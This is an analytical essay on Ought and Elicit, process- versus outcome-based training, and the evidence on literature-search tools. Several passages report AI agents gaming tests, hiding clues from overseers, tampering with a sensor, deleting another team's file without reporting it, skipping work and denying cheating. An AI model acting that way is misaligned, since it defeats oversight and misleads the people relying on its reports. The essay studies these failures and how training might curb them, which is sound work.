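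Less dramatic cheating is common on such tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 records of what they did. Without special instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Forbidding specific behaviours and warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four of the models cheated more when given some of the instructions.

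Models may also fail to admit what they did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The agents in Stuhlmüller's story about 100 cancer-drug papers did admit what they had skipped, but only because someone asked. On The Cognitive Revolution, he blamed their training, which rewards a report that looks right to a reader who doesn't check.

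In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison of 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table uses data from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to show, for some of the agents, the share of runs in which each cheated.

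| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Stuhlmüller described all current models as outcome-trained, so something else must explain most of the spread in the table. It could be the quality of the reward signals, additional training against cheating, or the size of the model. The results for the two Google models differ almost eightfold. Developers can evidently prevent much of the cheating that these tests detect without switching to process-based systems, which Ought's 2022 writing gave little reason to expect.

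The low rates are less reassuring if models learned which shortcuts people look for instead of learning to do the task properly. Gray Swan can count only the cheating that it can recognise, but Ought worried most about cheating that nobody would notice. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate, as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not this is what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, but it is compatible with the model's 0.8% rate.

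Small rates also add up when people run agents many times. If each run has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is about 55% (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). At 4.1%, it is about 98%. Gray Swan's scenarios probably prompt more cheating than everyday work does, so the real figures should be lower. Still, someone who relies on the combined output of hundreds of runs, as in a large literature review, has reason to want each run checked.

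The evidence so far supports Ought's view that outcome training produces gaming, but it also suggests, contrary to Ought's view, that developers can control the gaming they can see. The main remaining disagreement is about gaming that people can't see, and benchmarks of this sort can't settle it.

### Whether process-based training would have done better

Problems with outcome training don't show that process-based training would have worked. No leading laboratory has trained a general-purpose model mainly on process, so any comparison of the two has to rely on theory and small experiments.

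Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined the theory in *Thoughts on process-based supervision* (2023). He discussed a version proposed by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, in which an AI thinks for a while without outside contact and then proposes something. A person judges the proposal before anyone acts on it, and only that judgement affects the training. Suppose the AI drafts an email that subtly manipulates its recipient. Outcome-based training rewards the manipulation if the recipient does what the AI's developers wanted. Karnofsky's version doesn't reward it for succeeding, because the training ignores what happens after the email is sent.

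Byrnes thought this would help avoid accidentally rewarding bad behaviour, but it would not rule out an AI that had acquired bad goals in some other way and hid them. He worried more about lost capability. He expected truly capable AI to pursue goals over many steps and learn from what works, and he thought that restricting the reward to what a person approves in advance might leave it unable to do anything important. In that case, the alignment tax would be potentially infinite. He noted that this depended on his own view of how such AI would work. He also set aside Ought's version, which he took to rest on limiting how much thinking goes on inside any opaque part.

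The Riemann proof illustrates his concern about losing capability. Alpöge supervised the work, but by his own account Claude was far ahead of him towards the end. If he had had to approve each step based on whether it looked promising to him, he might well have rejected some that the proof needed. His approval was unnecessary because Lean could check the proof. No equivalent tool exists for a policy plan, so a developer who rejects outcome training has to rely on a supervisor who may be less capable than the AI.

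Researchers at DeepMind tested a training method close to Karnofsky's version in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Rohin Shah, who had defended task decomposition against Wentworth, was one of them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. If r_t is the reward at step t, and we ignore the usual discount on later rewards, then

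ordinary credit for step t = r_t + r_(t+1) + r_(t+2) + …

MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's opinion in their place:

MONA credit for step t = r_t + a_t

Here a_t is how useful the overseer expects the step to be. The overseer can think as far ahead as it likes, but the model gets no reward for later benefits that the overseer did not foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the model earned credit for its tests based only on whether they looked like good tests, and the finished programs were more often correct. The shift towards easy tests under ordinary training closely resembles Ought's 2022 example of an extraction step that drifts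 towards whatever makes the next step score well.

In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The reward came from past decisions biased by nationality. Ordinary training led the model to hide clues about nationality in the summary that it could use when deciding on the loan, and MONA prevented this.

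The third was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task once it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more than one for a higher reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended. This is a toy version of the sensor tampering that Ought had forecast. The researchers also found that the cheating could return if they based the overseer's approval on the results the agent achieved, which suggests that step labels derived from outcomes could carry the same risk.

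MONA agents earned less measured reward than ordinary agents, but the ordinary agents earned the extra reward by cheating, so losing it was an improvement in these settings. The more important drawback, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged, is that MONA could miss good plans whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Their experiments hardly tested this, because the overseer could easily recognise a good test or a sensible push. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as a flattering answer that wins approval by itself.

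The experiments therefore support Ought on honesty more than on capability. Cutting the link between a step and its later rewards prevented specific kinds of gaming, even when the overseer could not detect them. For hard-to-verify tasks, how well training works would depend on the quality of the approval. Baig and colleagues estimated 77% agreement between researchers, but from pairs they had selected because people agreed about them, so the signal would be noisier on an ordinary pair of research proposals. MONA also trains a single network, so it is evidence for judging steps separately but not for building a system out of small, understandable parts.

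Ought did not foresee that outcome-trained models would do much of their reasoning in readable text. This text gives people some of the visibility Ought had expected only from process-based systems. Laboratories generally avoid grading it, because grading can make it a less honest account of the model's reasoning.

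## Elicit since 2024: a company built on outcome-trained models

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek published R1, Elicit argued on its blog that reinforcement learning might improve language models for now but could not deliver safe, long-term intelligence. By March or April, it had begun rebuilding its product around models that other companies had trained with reinforcement learning. Elicit had no leading model of its own, and Stuhlmüller said on The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026 that it was not trying to train one. It still did a little fine-tuning, mostly to keep costs reasonable at scale.

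### Users, money and customers

Elicit's audience grew very quickly in its first two years and much more slowly after that.

| Date | Monthly users | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | about 1,500 | – |
| August 2022 | about 10,000 | 61% |
| September 2023 | over 200,000 | 26% |
| February 2025 | over 400,000 | 4% |

The job site Simplify reports that Elicit now claims five million users. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because Simplify gives no period, so it may include everyone who ever signed up. Simplify also dates the 400,000 figure to 2023, when Elicit itself was reporting half as many users.

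The 400,000 figure comes from Elicit's February 2025 announcement that it had raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. Spark Capital and Footwork led the round, and three earlier investors, including Fifty Years, invested again. Simplify lists no later round and puts total funding at $31 million, which matches the two announced rounds. The announcement came in the last days of the financial year in which Ought reported $8.19 million of unexplained income, an amount that would buy about 8% of Elicit at the $100 million valuation. Ought may have earned it by selling Elicit shares to the new investors, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence.

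Revenue would be the most useful figure for a developer deciding whether to copy Elicit, but the published part of Elicit's April 2026 investor update doesn't include it. Elicit does report there that it has agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest drug companies, or about six. By June, The Cognitive Revolution put the number at seven. These agreements are better evidence of commercial value than a count of monthly users, many of whom pay nothing, but an agreement might cover one small team or a whole research division.

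In August 2026 Elicit described how some customers used the product. A clinical director at one of the five largest drug companies used it to choose outcomes for vaccine research, and a patent attorney used it to build tables of earlier science. Elicit chose these examples and named none of the people. Researchers clearly use the product and drug companies buy it, but it is much less clear how large the business is, or how much of its success comes from the way Elicit supervises its models.

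### A model that writes the procedure

In early 2025 Elicit's main product for systematic reviews searched for papers, screened them, extracted data and wrote a report, always in that order. This suited reviews of academic papers, but not questions that required comparing products across regulatory filings or company announcements. When Elicit introduced research agents that December, it acknowledged that users with such questions had been leaving to piece the information together by hand.

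Byun said on The Cognitive Revolution that the rebuild took most of a year, much of it spent working out how to keep Elicit transparent and its treatment of documents uniform without losing the flexibility of the newest models. One reason to avoid too much fixed structure was the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

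Elicit's answer was a special-purpose language. A frontier model writes a program in this language, and ordinary software runs it. The language's basic operations are research tasks, such as screening a set of papers or extracting data from them. The software calls other models, often smaller and cheaper ones, to do the individual tasks.

Suppose someone asks whether a class of cancer drugs damages the heart, and a search returns 100 papers. The program might first check whether the patients in each paper took one of these drugs. If 60 papers pass, it would then extract the dose, the number of patients and any heart problems from each. That makes 100 screening calls and 60 extraction calls. The model that wrote the program no longer works through the list itself, so it can't become less thorough partway through.

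The founders tested Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit on a task involving about 100 toxicology papers. Research agents reported that they had not analysed all of them, and this design prevents papers from being skipped in that way. Stuhlmüller called the experiment anecdotal and did not say how many papers each assistant, including Elicit, had read, so it only illustrates the problem.

Elicit guarantees that every document goes through the same steps, but not that the answers are correct. If each extraction is right 92% of the time, extracting one item from each of 100 papers will still produce about eight wrong entries. The program may also contain the wrong questions, which would then be applied to every paper.

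The guarantee matters most when the answer is that something does not exist. Stuhlmüller pointed out that a user can test a program written by a model, but has no similar test when a model reports that no paper refutes a claim. The user has to know that the search would have found such a paper, so the evidence must come from how the search was done. For the same reason, a faultless procedure is of little use if the search finds only some of the relevant papers.

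### How much of the literature Elicit finds

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested this on four completed reviews. In February and March 2025, before the rebuild, they entered each review's question into the systematic-review mode of Elicit's paid Pro plan. Elicit screened the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, using criteria the researchers had matched to the original review. The table shows how many of the eligible studies each method found.

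| Subject of the review | Known eligible studies | Elicit | Original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 58 | 16 (28%) | 56 (97%) |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 51 | 13 (25%) | 50 (98%) |
| Drugs that widen blood vessels, in fertility treatment | 52 | 36 (69%) | 48 (92%) |
| Breast reconstruction after mastectomy | 45 | 16 (36%) | 41 (91%) |

On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible studies and the original searches found 94.5%. The comparison slightly favours the original searches, because the total excludes studies that neither method found. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed, which makes it useful as a second search.

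Lau and Golder found that of the 125 studies Elicit missed, 91 never reached the top 500 and the other 34 were wrongly screened out. Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searched, listed 76 of the 91, so the problem was usually the ranking, not the coverage. Users could inspect and overrule the screening in a spreadsheet with a column for each criterion, but they had no comparable view of how Elicit chose the 500, where most of the losses occurred.

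The paper also compares precision, the share of retrieved papers that belong in the review, and reports 41.8% for Elicit against 7.55% for the original searches. The two figures are not comparable because the researchers measured Elicit's precision after it had screened the papers and the original searches' precision before any screening.

Repeating a search could also change the result. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the same Elicit search returned 246, 169 and 172 articles when run three times in another 2025 study.

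A general assistant did better than Elicit on a smaller task. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5, Elicit, two other AI tools and PubMed, the standard medical database, on four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. The researchers collected up to ten references at a time, and three specialists rated them without knowing their source. The specialists judged 90% of ChatGPT-5's references relevant and 20% of those from Scite, the weakest tool, with Elicit somewhere in between. The researchers used the free versions, between August 2025 and January 2026, and ran each prompt only once.

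Di Febo and colleagues then asked ChatGPT-5 for longer lists, to match the 59 studies in four published reviews. It missed 34 of the studies and invented ten references, all after the eleventh entry on a list. They did not give Elicit this task, although it is the kind on which a fixed procedure should help most.

### How accurately Elicit reads a paper

Elicit does much better once it has the right paper. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ChatGPT on 30 articles from three reviews, checking both against data that two people had already extracted. In July 2024, Elicit retrieved 92% of the relevant data and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, retrieved 89%, a difference that could be due to chance. Elicit gave made-up or mislabelled data in four of its 90 answers, and ChatGPT in three. Elicit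 saved the researchers effort because it could process many articles at once, whereas ChatGPT needed a new chat for each one.

An earlier study was more favorable to Elicit. In a 2024 preprint that Elicit quotes in its own evaluation, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, consistently rated Elicit's answers about fisheries papers above GPT-4-Turbo's.

Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, which covered seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. They wrote instructions for extracting 90 items of information and refined each up to five times. Twenty of the instructions never reached the required accuracy, and the others were right about 87% of the time on new papers. On a subset of 208 values, Elicit disagreed with the human standard 10.6% of the time, while two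 people disagreed 1.9% of the time. Elicit made some of its mistakes by misunderstanding the question. For example, it often treated a mention of ethics approval as evidence that a study had registered its protocol in advance.

The researchers also repeated the extractions from other accounts, using the same instructions and papers. About 90% of the values matched, but the reasoning Elicit displayed beside them matched only 30% of the time. After Elicit moved all users to a "high accuracy" setting in May 2025, 77% of the values matched the first run and none of the reasoning did. Accuracy was 82%, slightly lower than before, though the difference could be due to chance.

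This does not show that the explanations were false, since the same reason can be worded differently, but it is a problem for a product marketed as transparent. A user may accept a value because the reasoning beside it sounds right, even though the model would have given different reasons at another time. A quotation from the paper is safer to rely on because the user can look it up.

Results in other studies depend heavily on what the researchers counted as an error. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared Elicit with a human reviewer on 20 randomised trials. Elicit extracted more than the reviewer in 29.3% of cases and the same information in 20.7%. In the remaining half, it matched the reviewer only in part or deviated. By contrast, *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in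 Competitive Athletes*, a 2026 sports nutrition review, reports errors in three of Elicit's 15 study entries, affecting about 0.9% of the individual fields.

### Elicit's own results

Elicit reports much higher figures for its newer versions. In May 2026 it announced results across 994 reviews from Cochrane, a publisher of high-quality medical reviews. Its search found 95% of the relevant studies, and its screening kept 97% at the abstract stage and 99% at the full-text stage. If these rates multiply, about 91% of the relevant studies would remain after screening (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99), more than twice the share Lau and Golder measured 14 months earlier.

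Some of this improvement is probably real. Elicit has since added keyword searching, which it describes as fully reproducible, and now lets users combine several searches. But the company ran the test itself and may not have counted the same things as Lau and Golder. The outside studies described above all used versions from January 2026 or earlier, so they cannot confirm or refute the new figures.

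In August 2026 Elicit went beyond reading papers and tested advice on decisions with *BioDecisionBench*, a set of 40 tasks drawn from 26 cases of poor reasoning in the life sciences. In one task, a user asks whether to fund a trial of giving immunotherapy earlier in the day. A good answer should cover how fragile the evidence is. Elicit pointed out that the apparent benefit disappeared when the cut-off for "early" was moved from 3:48 pm to 3:18 pm. Three AI judges scored each answer against a rubric.

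| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Elicit Research Agent | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% |
| Three specialised science agents | 45.6% to 48.6% |

Elicit's lead came from a final round of criticism, in which a second model criticises the first model's answer using guidance on common reasoning errors, and the first model revises it. In preliminary tests without this round, Elicit did not outperform the other systems. The company wrote both the guidance and the benchmark, which cover the same kinds of error. Someone could also add a similar round to Claude or GPT with a few instructions. The result is therefore good evidence that targeted criticism helps, but poor evidence that the rest of Elicit's system does.

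Elicit presents the benchmark as a measure of process as well as answers, but the rubric items it published all describe what a finished answer should contain or avoid, so a grader could score them without knowing how the system had worked. In its product log, Elicit (2026) also described models as "trained on" the benchmark, which would undermine the score. This may be loose wording, since Stuhlmüller had said in June that the company was not training models on this kind of task.

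### World models and tasks nobody can check

Even when extraction is accurate, thousands of findings still have to be combined. Stuhlmüller ran into this problem when he used Elicit to look for treatments for a friend with cancer. After filtering, he still had perhaps 5,000 relevant papers. He doubted that a model could reason coherently about all of them at once, even if they fitted into its input.

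Stuhlmüller had also found that users could change models' judgements too easily. A model might put the chance that a clinical trial will fail at 30%. If the user then mentions how often trials fail on average, the model revises the number, and if the user points out that there is little research on the molecule, it revises the number again. An expert would usually have considered both facts already. He concluded that many of the models' probabilities were not based on a coherent picture of the situation.

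Elicit is trying to supply that picture from outside the model. Its "world models" are sets of records that AI systems build and update as they read, and that people can inspect. Their form depends on the subject, such as a diagram of causes and effects for a drug's mechanism or a spreadsheet for a company's revenue. The records should help a model predict what will happen, what would happen if a patient took a different drug, and what would have happened if the patient had taken it earlier. The answers also have to agree with one another.

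Software can check some of this agreement. Suppose the records give a drug a 60% chance of succeeding in its final trial, and a 90% chance of approval if it succeeds and no chance if it fails. The chance of approval must then be 54% (0.6 × 0.9). If the model uses 70% when advising a client, a program can flag the contradiction without any other information about the drug. But the check doesn't test whether the 60% was sensible, so a consistent world model can still be wrong.

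Stuhlmüller called this an ongoing research project and was careful not to claim that Elicit had solved it. One difficulty is that no single representation captures a whole situation, so a change in one has to carry over to the others. Otherwise, a model might make different forecasts from the spreadsheet and the product plan.

World models are part of a broader plan. In April 2026, Elicit told investors that its business was increasingly turning hard-to-verify tasks into easy-to-verify ones. For a company's strategy, this could mean tracing each claim to a source, looking for contradictions with earlier claims, or dividing the problem differently to see whether the conclusion changes.

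Stuhlmüller thought such checks could find many errors in a finished piece of work. He was much less confident about breaking a whole strategy into parts that someone could formally verify. He also doubted that the checks would be good enough to use as a reward in training, because a model would learn to exploit whatever they missed. At the time, he found models "surprisingly useless" for planning Elicit's own strategy, even when they had access to his email and Slack messages.

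The plan departs from Ought's original idea, which in 2022 was to use small steps so that a person could check them. Elicit now expects more of its work to go into making tasks easier for the model to verify, because it considers this the main requirement for getting large amounts of useful work out of AI. This makes commercial sense when a run involves thousands of steps, but it means relying on outcome-trained models to catch each other's mistakes.

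### What is still process-based

Elicit is now a mixture, and its parts belong at different points on Ought's spectrum.

| Part of the product | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| The models that do the work | Outcome-based: other companies trained them |
| The plan for a task | Mixed: an outcome-trained model writes it, but as explicit steps |
| Carrying out the plan | Process-based: software applies the same steps to every document |
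| Choosing a model for each step | Process-based: Elicit tests models on the step's own job |
| Advice on decisions | Mostly outcome-based: Elicit scores the finished answer against a rubric |

Elicit chooses models partly as Ought recommended, by judging each component on its own task. It does not let users pick a model, because it thinks small differences between models matter for particular jobs. Stuhlmüller recalled that when Elicit compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3 Pro, Opus extracted data more accurately, but the evidence directly supported more of Gemini's claims, by at least five percentage points or so. Ought also wanted components small enough to limit what could be hidden in them, and Elicit has largely given that up.

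Users cannot always see these choices. The sports-nutrition review reported that Elicit had used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families and that the review team had no control over which model did what.

Stuhlmüller thinks users can still check part of a model's process even when they can't check its private reasoning. For instance, a user might see from a log of the model's tool use that it never opened a paper's methods section. If the model then draws a conclusion that depends on the methods, the user knows something is wrong. Stuhlmüller would also like models to attach a "certificate" to their answers, which would give evidence that they did the right reasoning, much as a formal proof does in mathematics. He considers this idea very underdeveloped outside mathematics.

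Elicit's product is becoming more flexible. In September 2026, the company began turning its separate tools for finding papers and extracting data into skills that the Research Agent can use within a longer task. Customers who need a fixed method can still use an API for systematic reviews, which lets them control the search, screening criteria, extraction and report.

### Health economics and the plan for 2026

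Drug companies' health economists are such customers. Their work is valuable and hard to check. It also suits Elicit because important decisions tend to be made in regulated settings that require transparency, records and security. If a regulator asks why a company's analysis left out an unfavourable trial, the company needs to give a better reason than that a model excluded it.

Byun gave two further commercial reasons on The Cognitive Revolution. Regulation forces every drug company to do some of this work in almost the same way, so none gains an advantage by building its own software for it. Elicit also replaces outside services, on which customers spend much more than on computing, so it can charge for thorough work that uses many model calls.

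Health economics may be less central to the business than the investor update suggests. Two months after that update, Byun said Elicit's largest concentration of life-science work was in early-stage research, such as ranking genes as possible drug targets. *BioDecisionBench* also leans towards drug development rather than pricing. Early-stage researchers can eventually test many ideas in the lab, so this work provides more feedback than the long-range decisions Elicit ultimately wants to support.

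Elicit's 2026 plan is to complete the demonstration in health economics, continue the technical work, and expand into policy, government and other industries sooner than would normally feel right. It is hurrying because a set of forecasts puts the median date for AI to match human researchers at the leading laboratories around 2030. To grow fast enough, Elicit wants to automate its own work until it can act like a company with 10 or 100 times as many people.

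It has got furthest with software. An employee can mark a request in Slack with an emoji, and a system called "the line" will write a specification, make the change, record a video of the test, review the code and release it. By June 2026, the line was releasing 30 to 50 changes a week without human help. Stuhlmüller did not expect the whole company to run this way by the end of the year, because models are still poor at identifying when a person is needed. He said it is not good enough for a model to be right only 80% of the time about which changes are safe to release unreviewed. Elicit expects building relationships with agencies and large companies to be even harder to speed up, so it wants to start now.

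## Whether the product changed what others built

In 2023 Elicit said it would show users, companies and laboratories how process-based systems should work. Its influence on the laboratories is the easiest to trace, because researchers, unlike most product teams, name their sources.

### Whom the laboratories credited

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind noted in their 2022 comparison that Ought's April post and informal discussion had already framed the choice as process versus outcomes. As far as they knew, theirs was the first experimental paper to discuss it. Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI cited the same post for their claim that process supervision is safer. They modelled their experiment on DeepMind's and thanked Uesato for his feedback. Neither paper offers Elicit as evidence that a process-based system can compete, although Ought had built it partly to provide that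 evidence.

Ought had credited Uesato with some of the ideas in its post, and he had commented on a draft. He was already working on the subject in 2020, when he and other DeepMind researchers published decoupled approval, a training method that keeps the feedback on an action from depending directly on the action's results. An assistant trained this way would gain nothing from manipulating its users into reporting more satisfaction later.

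OpenAI had its own precedent from 2021, when a team that included Christiano and Jan Leike trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising parts and then combining the summaries. People judged the individual summaries because judging summaries of entire books would have taken far too long. Leike later co-wrote OpenAI's paper on grading steps.

Ought's ideas and the laboratories' experiments therefore resemble each other mostly because they share sources. DeepMind and OpenAI would probably have compared the two kinds of feedback without Ought, perhaps a little later and under other names. Ought helped popularise the names. Nearly 50 forum posts and comments link to its essay, the latest from December 2025, although several are Ought's own and some are duplicates.

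DeepMind's later work fits the same pattern. *MONA* describes a method that rewards a step based on an overseer's opinion of it rather than its later results. This method is much closer to Uesato's 2020 research than to anything in Elicit.

### An endorsement and a test at Anthropic

In March 2023, six months before Elicit became a company, Anthropic endorsed process-based training in a statement of its views on AI safety. It compared learning by trial and error with learning from a coach who cares more about a student's methods than about the results of practice rounds. Anthropic thought that training AI only on process might be the simplest way to deal with many safety problems, and said it "may be the most promising path" to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability. Anthropic did not credit anyone for the idea in the statement.

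Anthropic researchers soon tested a form of factored cognition. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examines whether splitting up a question makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer. The researchers credited Stuhlmüller's 2018 work, and the forum post announcing their results links to Ought's essay. This is the clearest case of a leading laboratory testing an idea associated with Ought, but the idea was five years old and did not depend on the product.

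One of their questions was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons through the question in one pass. With factored decomposition, it first lists subquestions, such as how many members each band had. It then answers each one in a separate call that doesn't include the original question, and uses those answers in a final call to reach a conclusion. The researchers also tried an intermediate version, in which the model writes and answers subquestions with everything in one context.

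The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. To test whether the model relied on its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. They also added misleading hints, such as a user's suggested answer, to measure how much accuracy fell.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
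|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes (score) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading hints (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Higher sensitivity is better, because an answer that stays the same after someone corrupts the reasoning probably didn't depend on it. The separate contexts did best on all three tests of the reasoning, which supports Stuhlmüller's 2022 argument that a model that sees only a small part of a problem has less room to reason in ways it doesn't write down. But they were 4.2 points less accurate than the ordinary chain of thought, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the chain of thought.

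Anthropic had therefore accepted much of Ought's safety argument by 2023 and had evidence for part of it. But if Stuhlmüller's description of all current models is right, Anthropic still trained its models on outcomes. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought the labs often grade finished outputs against rubrics, including on whether they look like expert reasoning, but do little to evaluate the process that produced them.

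He suggested a test they could run. Someone would hide a model's forecast, look only at the data the model used and the hypotheses it considered, and judge whether that process was likely to produce a good forecast. He was speculating about the laboratories' private work, but a founder who wanted to claim influence would have had reason to guess the opposite.

### Anthropic's dynamic workflows

The closest match to Elicit's current design is dynamic workflows, a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Claude writes a program that divides a task among other copies of Claude, each with its own instructions and its own view of the material. A launch post of 28 May 2026, quoted by TestingCatalog, promised a plan that Claude "strictly follows". Stuhlmüller thought the feature had properties similar to those of the language Elicit's agents use.

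Elicit and Anthropic were solving the same problem. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains that Claude may stop a long task early and declare it finished, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. Stuhlmüller's toxicology test exposed the same failure. Anthropic also suggests having one agent list the factual claims in a report and others check each one separately, which is very close to the method Elicit's researchers tested on summaries in 2023.

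Anthropic traces the feature to earlier work with Claude Code. Its staff had already built custom programs around Claude Code for research, security analysis and code review, and users could write fixed workflows themselves. By 2026, Anthropic considered Claude good enough to write a new program for each task. InfoQ (2026) reports early reactions that the feature formalises what many developers were already assembling by hand. Anthropic could have copied the idea from Elicit, which introduced its research agents in December 2025, about five months before Anthropic's launch, but neither of Anthropic's posts about the feature mentions Ought or Elicit.

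Independent discovery is the more likely explanation, because many people were using the same models, running into the same failures and trying a fix that programmers commonly use. The missing credit is only weak evidence of this, since product announcements rarely name what inspired the product. Elicit also tests Claude models for its own use and may have told Anthropic privately where the models failed.

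The resemblance is weak evidence too. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Elicit influenced Anthropic. If such a feature was 90% likely by mid-2026 with Elicit's influence and 80% likely without it, seeing the feature should raise the observer's estimate only to about 11%.

Whatever its origin, the feature supports the commercial half of Ought's argument, because Anthropic presents it as a way to get better results. In the main example, from Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, Jarred Sumner used the feature to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. The work took eleven days and produced about 750,000 lines of code, which passed 99.8% of the existing tests.

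This success is a problem for the idea of an existence proof, because a small company's demonstration makes little difference if explicit steps are so clearly useful that a laboratory adopts them by itself. A demonstration matters most for a useful method that few people would otherwise try. Bun also came with a large set of tests, so the translation was much easier to check than the forecasts and policy decisions that Ought originally had in mind.

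### Citations and visible steps in other tools

Elicit was not the first to show users where an answer came from. OpenAI's WebGPT was already collecting quotations in December 2021, and in March 2022 DeepMind researchers described a model that supported its answers with verified quotes. Elicit was developing its literature-review tool at about the same time. OpenAI and DeepMind had their own reason to provide sources, because users find it hard to rely on even a correct answer without them.

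Citations later spread to systems with very different training. Deep Research, which OpenAI trained end to end and released in 2025, produces reports with citations. Anthropic's research tool for Claude Code searches the web, has agents challenge the claims they find, and writes a report with citations. But in 2026 Byun said that other models would provide citations if users pushed them, but sometimes then found that a source did not exist, whereas Elicit required at least one citation for every claim. She was comparing her own product with its rivals, so this is not independent evidence.

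A citation also reveals little about process. A reader can use it to check one claim against one paper, but not to find out which papers the search missed or why the system excluded others.

Rivals might have copied specific features of Elicit, such as its table with a row for each paper and a column for each question. But many reviewers already organised their data in tables, so a similar design in another product would not show that its makers got the idea from Elicit.

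In the best-documented case of reuse, an outside developer adapted ICE, Ought's viewer for model calls, to work with LangChain. Byun thought ICE was probably the first tool of its kind and, like many of Ought's projects, a bit early. The adaptation shows that somebody found Ought's work useful enough to build on, but not that later tools for monitoring language models derive from it.

### What reviewers and health agencies require

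Rule-makers have asked for some of the things Elicit provides. NICE advises England's health service on which treatments are worth paying for, so drug companies have to satisfy it. In a 2024 position statement, it told companies to use AI in their evidence only where this adds demonstrable value, to declare and explain that use, and to keep a capable person involved.

In 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that work on evidence reviews issued a joint position supporting RAISE, a set of recommendations for the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. Under this position, the people who write a review remain responsible for it. They must be able to show that AI does not undermine its rigour, and they must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

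These requirements favour tools that keep records. A list of the criteria and the decision on each paper greatly helps a reviewer who has to explain how AI screened 5,000 papers. But the requirements concern disclosure, accuracy and human responsibility, not how a developer trained the model. A review team could meet them with one large outcome-trained system if the team tested the system properly, reported its use and checked the results.

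Elicit seems to have benefited from these rules more than it shaped them. Reviewers expected explicit and reproducible methods long before Ought copied those methods. Elicit may have had some useful but unintended influence as a test subject. Independent researchers found that it missed many eligible studies, and results like theirs give rule-makers a good reason to demand validation.

It is harder to tell whether ordinary users learned to demand transparency. One early user of dynamic workflows told Anthropic that the feature let a team trust longer runs "without losing visibility". Another, quoted by InfoQ, was pleased with the speed and autonomy but had not yet checked the output in detail. Two comments are weak evidence about users in general, but they suggest that people can value visible steps without looking at them.

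### The missing comparison

Elicit's influence is the difference between what others built and what they would have built without it, and nobody can observe the latter. Interviews and internal design documents could show whether Anthropic's engineers had used Elicit, or whether a DeepMind researcher started an experiment after reading Ought's post, though people often forget where an idea came from. Even this evidence could not rule out that the same people would have had the idea a few months later anyway.

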